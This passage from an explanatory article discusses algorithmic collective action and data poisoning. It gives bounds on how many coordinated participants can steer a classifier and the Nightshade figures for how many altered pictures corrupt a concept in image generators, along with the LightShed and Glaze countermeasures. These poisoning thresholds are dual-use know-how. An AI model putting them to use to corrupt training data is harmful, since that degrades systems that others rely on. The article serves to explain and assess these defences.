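| 200 | 0.02% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99% |

Each doubling of the number of members halves the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate. *Performative Prediction*, a survey from 2023, uses the success rate to calculate a minimum financial gain. It assumes that a favourable prediction is worth the same to everyone. If the signal doesn't reduce a member's ordinary income, the average gain is at least the success rate times that value. If promotion by the platform is worth $100 a month, growing from 500 to 1,000 members raises the guaranteed average gain from $80 to $90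 per member, while growing from 5,000 to 10,000 adds only $1 per member.

Below the threshold, recruiting matters much more, and it is also harder. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs c and that a non-member still enjoys a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining pays only if

success > c/(1 − γ)

With a cost of 0.1 and γ = 0.5, people have a reason to join once success exceeds 20%. With γ = 0.9, success would have to exceed 100%, so nobody joins. People can free-ride when the signal works for anyone who copies it after training. An organiser may therefore need to pay early members or keep the signal private until the group is large enough.

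Beyond the plateau, extra members are mainly a reserve in case others drop out or the platform discards some of their data. They can also do harm if they follow the instructions badly. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong character, the wrong positions or, in some tests, the wrong label. In one comparison, a group making up 0.25% of the data with 10% of its members making mistakes did better than one making up 0.5% with 40% making mistakes. The larger group still had more correct examples (0.3% of the data against 0.225%), so its incorrect examples weakened the group's effect.

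### Rival groups and different learning algorithms

Karan and colleagues extend the bound of Hardt and colleagues to two groups. People in the second group who use the first group's signal with a different label count as contrary examples, as do outsiders who have the signal by chance. If the first group has 1,000 members, and 300 people in the second group and 100 outsiders count as contrary examples, the bound guarantees the first group a success rate of about 60% in the worst case.

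That can be too pessimistic. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sides separately for each form of the signal. If both groups spread their examples over the same forms in the same way, the 1,000 members outnumber their opponents for every form, and an optimal learner follows them every time. Against 1,100 rivals and the same 100 outsiders, they would lose for every form, but an allied group of 300 with the same signal and label would put them ahead again. Estimation errors make the actual guarantee more conservative. The bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data.

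A group with a unique signal needs only enough examples for the model to learn it. If a rival adopts the same signal, the group also needs to outnumber the rival, so choosing a different signal may be easier than recruiting more members.

The platform's learning algorithm can change the required group size too. In *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) studied distributionally robust optimisation, which tries to reduce error on the part of the population where the model performs worst. They found that a group's effective size depends strongly on the algorithm, probably because this kind of training gives extra weight to examples the model gets wrong. A small group can therefore have more influence than its size suggests until the model learns its signal. Ben-Dov and colleagues also found that a group can benefit from ordinary training's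 preference for simple patterns. For fair learning algorithms, the effect of group size is not always in the same direction, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Human Aspects of Machine Learning* page.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, usually by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. Battiloro and colleagues cite *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) as evidence that this can impede collective action.

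### Nightshade and the share of a concept

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but an image generator trained on enough such pictures starts to draw something else, such as a cat, when asked for a dog.

Nightshade poisons training data but doesn't create a backdoor. The fault appears for ordinary requests, without a secret trigger, and users are meant to notice it. The purpose is to make unauthorised training costly. The fault also spreads to related words, so poisoning "dog" affects "puppy" and "husky".

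The altered pictures contradict the clean pictures of the same concept, so the number needed is best estimated as a share of the clean ones. In a model trained from scratch, the number needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and was about 2% of that number. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, only 0.012% relate to "alien" and 3.28% to "portrait". If the 2% rule held at that scale, which Shan and colleagues didn't test, artists would need about 1,400 altered pictures for "alien" and 390,000 for "portrait".

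Much smaller numbers worked when Shan and colleagues updated existing generators with 100,000 new pictures. For Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open model, the failure rate they wanted to cause was as follows:

| Altered pictures | The targeted concept | Closely related concepts | More distant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 76% | 22% |
| 200 | 96% | 94% | 36% |
| 300 | 97% | 96% | 55% |

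The third hundred poisoned examples added one point for the targeted concept but 19 for more distant ones. As with the faint patterns in the face-recognition experiments, extra poisoned examples still had an effect after the main curve had flattened.

The generators had each learned a typical concept from nearly a million pictures, and 2% of those would be about 20,000. A few hundred poisoned pictures probably sufficed because the update contained few clean pictures of each concept. Common concepts appear in roughly 0.07% of captions, or about 70 of the 100,000 new pictures. Artists who know that a company is updating an existing model can therefore plan for far fewer poisoned pictures than if the company were training a new one from scratch.

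Damaging a whole image generator takes a large fraction of the data used to update it. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, image quality fell noticeably for unrelated requests. Those 25,000 pictures made up a fifth of the update data.

### Whether the protection lasts

Shan and colleagues tested several countermeasures, and none did much. Removing pictures with an unusually high training loss caught 47% of the 300 altered ones, but the attack's success fell by less than 5%. The remaining 159 were enough because the attack had started with more pictures than it needed to reach the plateau. In a model poisoned with 500 pictures, success was still 84% after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

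Later evidence is much less favourable. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that learns what Nightshade's alterations look like from public examples, then detects and removes them. The University of Cambridge reports that it detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. If it misses one altered picture in 5,000, artists would have to post half a million for 100 to reach the training set unnoticed, so a reserve that allows for losing half the pictures would be far too small.

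LightShed also weakens another argument for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues had pointed out that a company able to detect altered pictures would probably discard them, which is what the artists want. LightShed restores the pictures, so the company can train on them instead. Because LightShed learns from known examples, it might not work on a new kind of alteration at first, but pictures already online with that alteration would lose their protection once someone had collected enough examples to train a remover.

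Glaze, a related tool that aims to stop people from fine-tuning a model to imitate an artist's style, has a similar weakness. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that version 2.0 changed pictures more visibly but protected them no better against imitators who first processed the images to weaken those changes.
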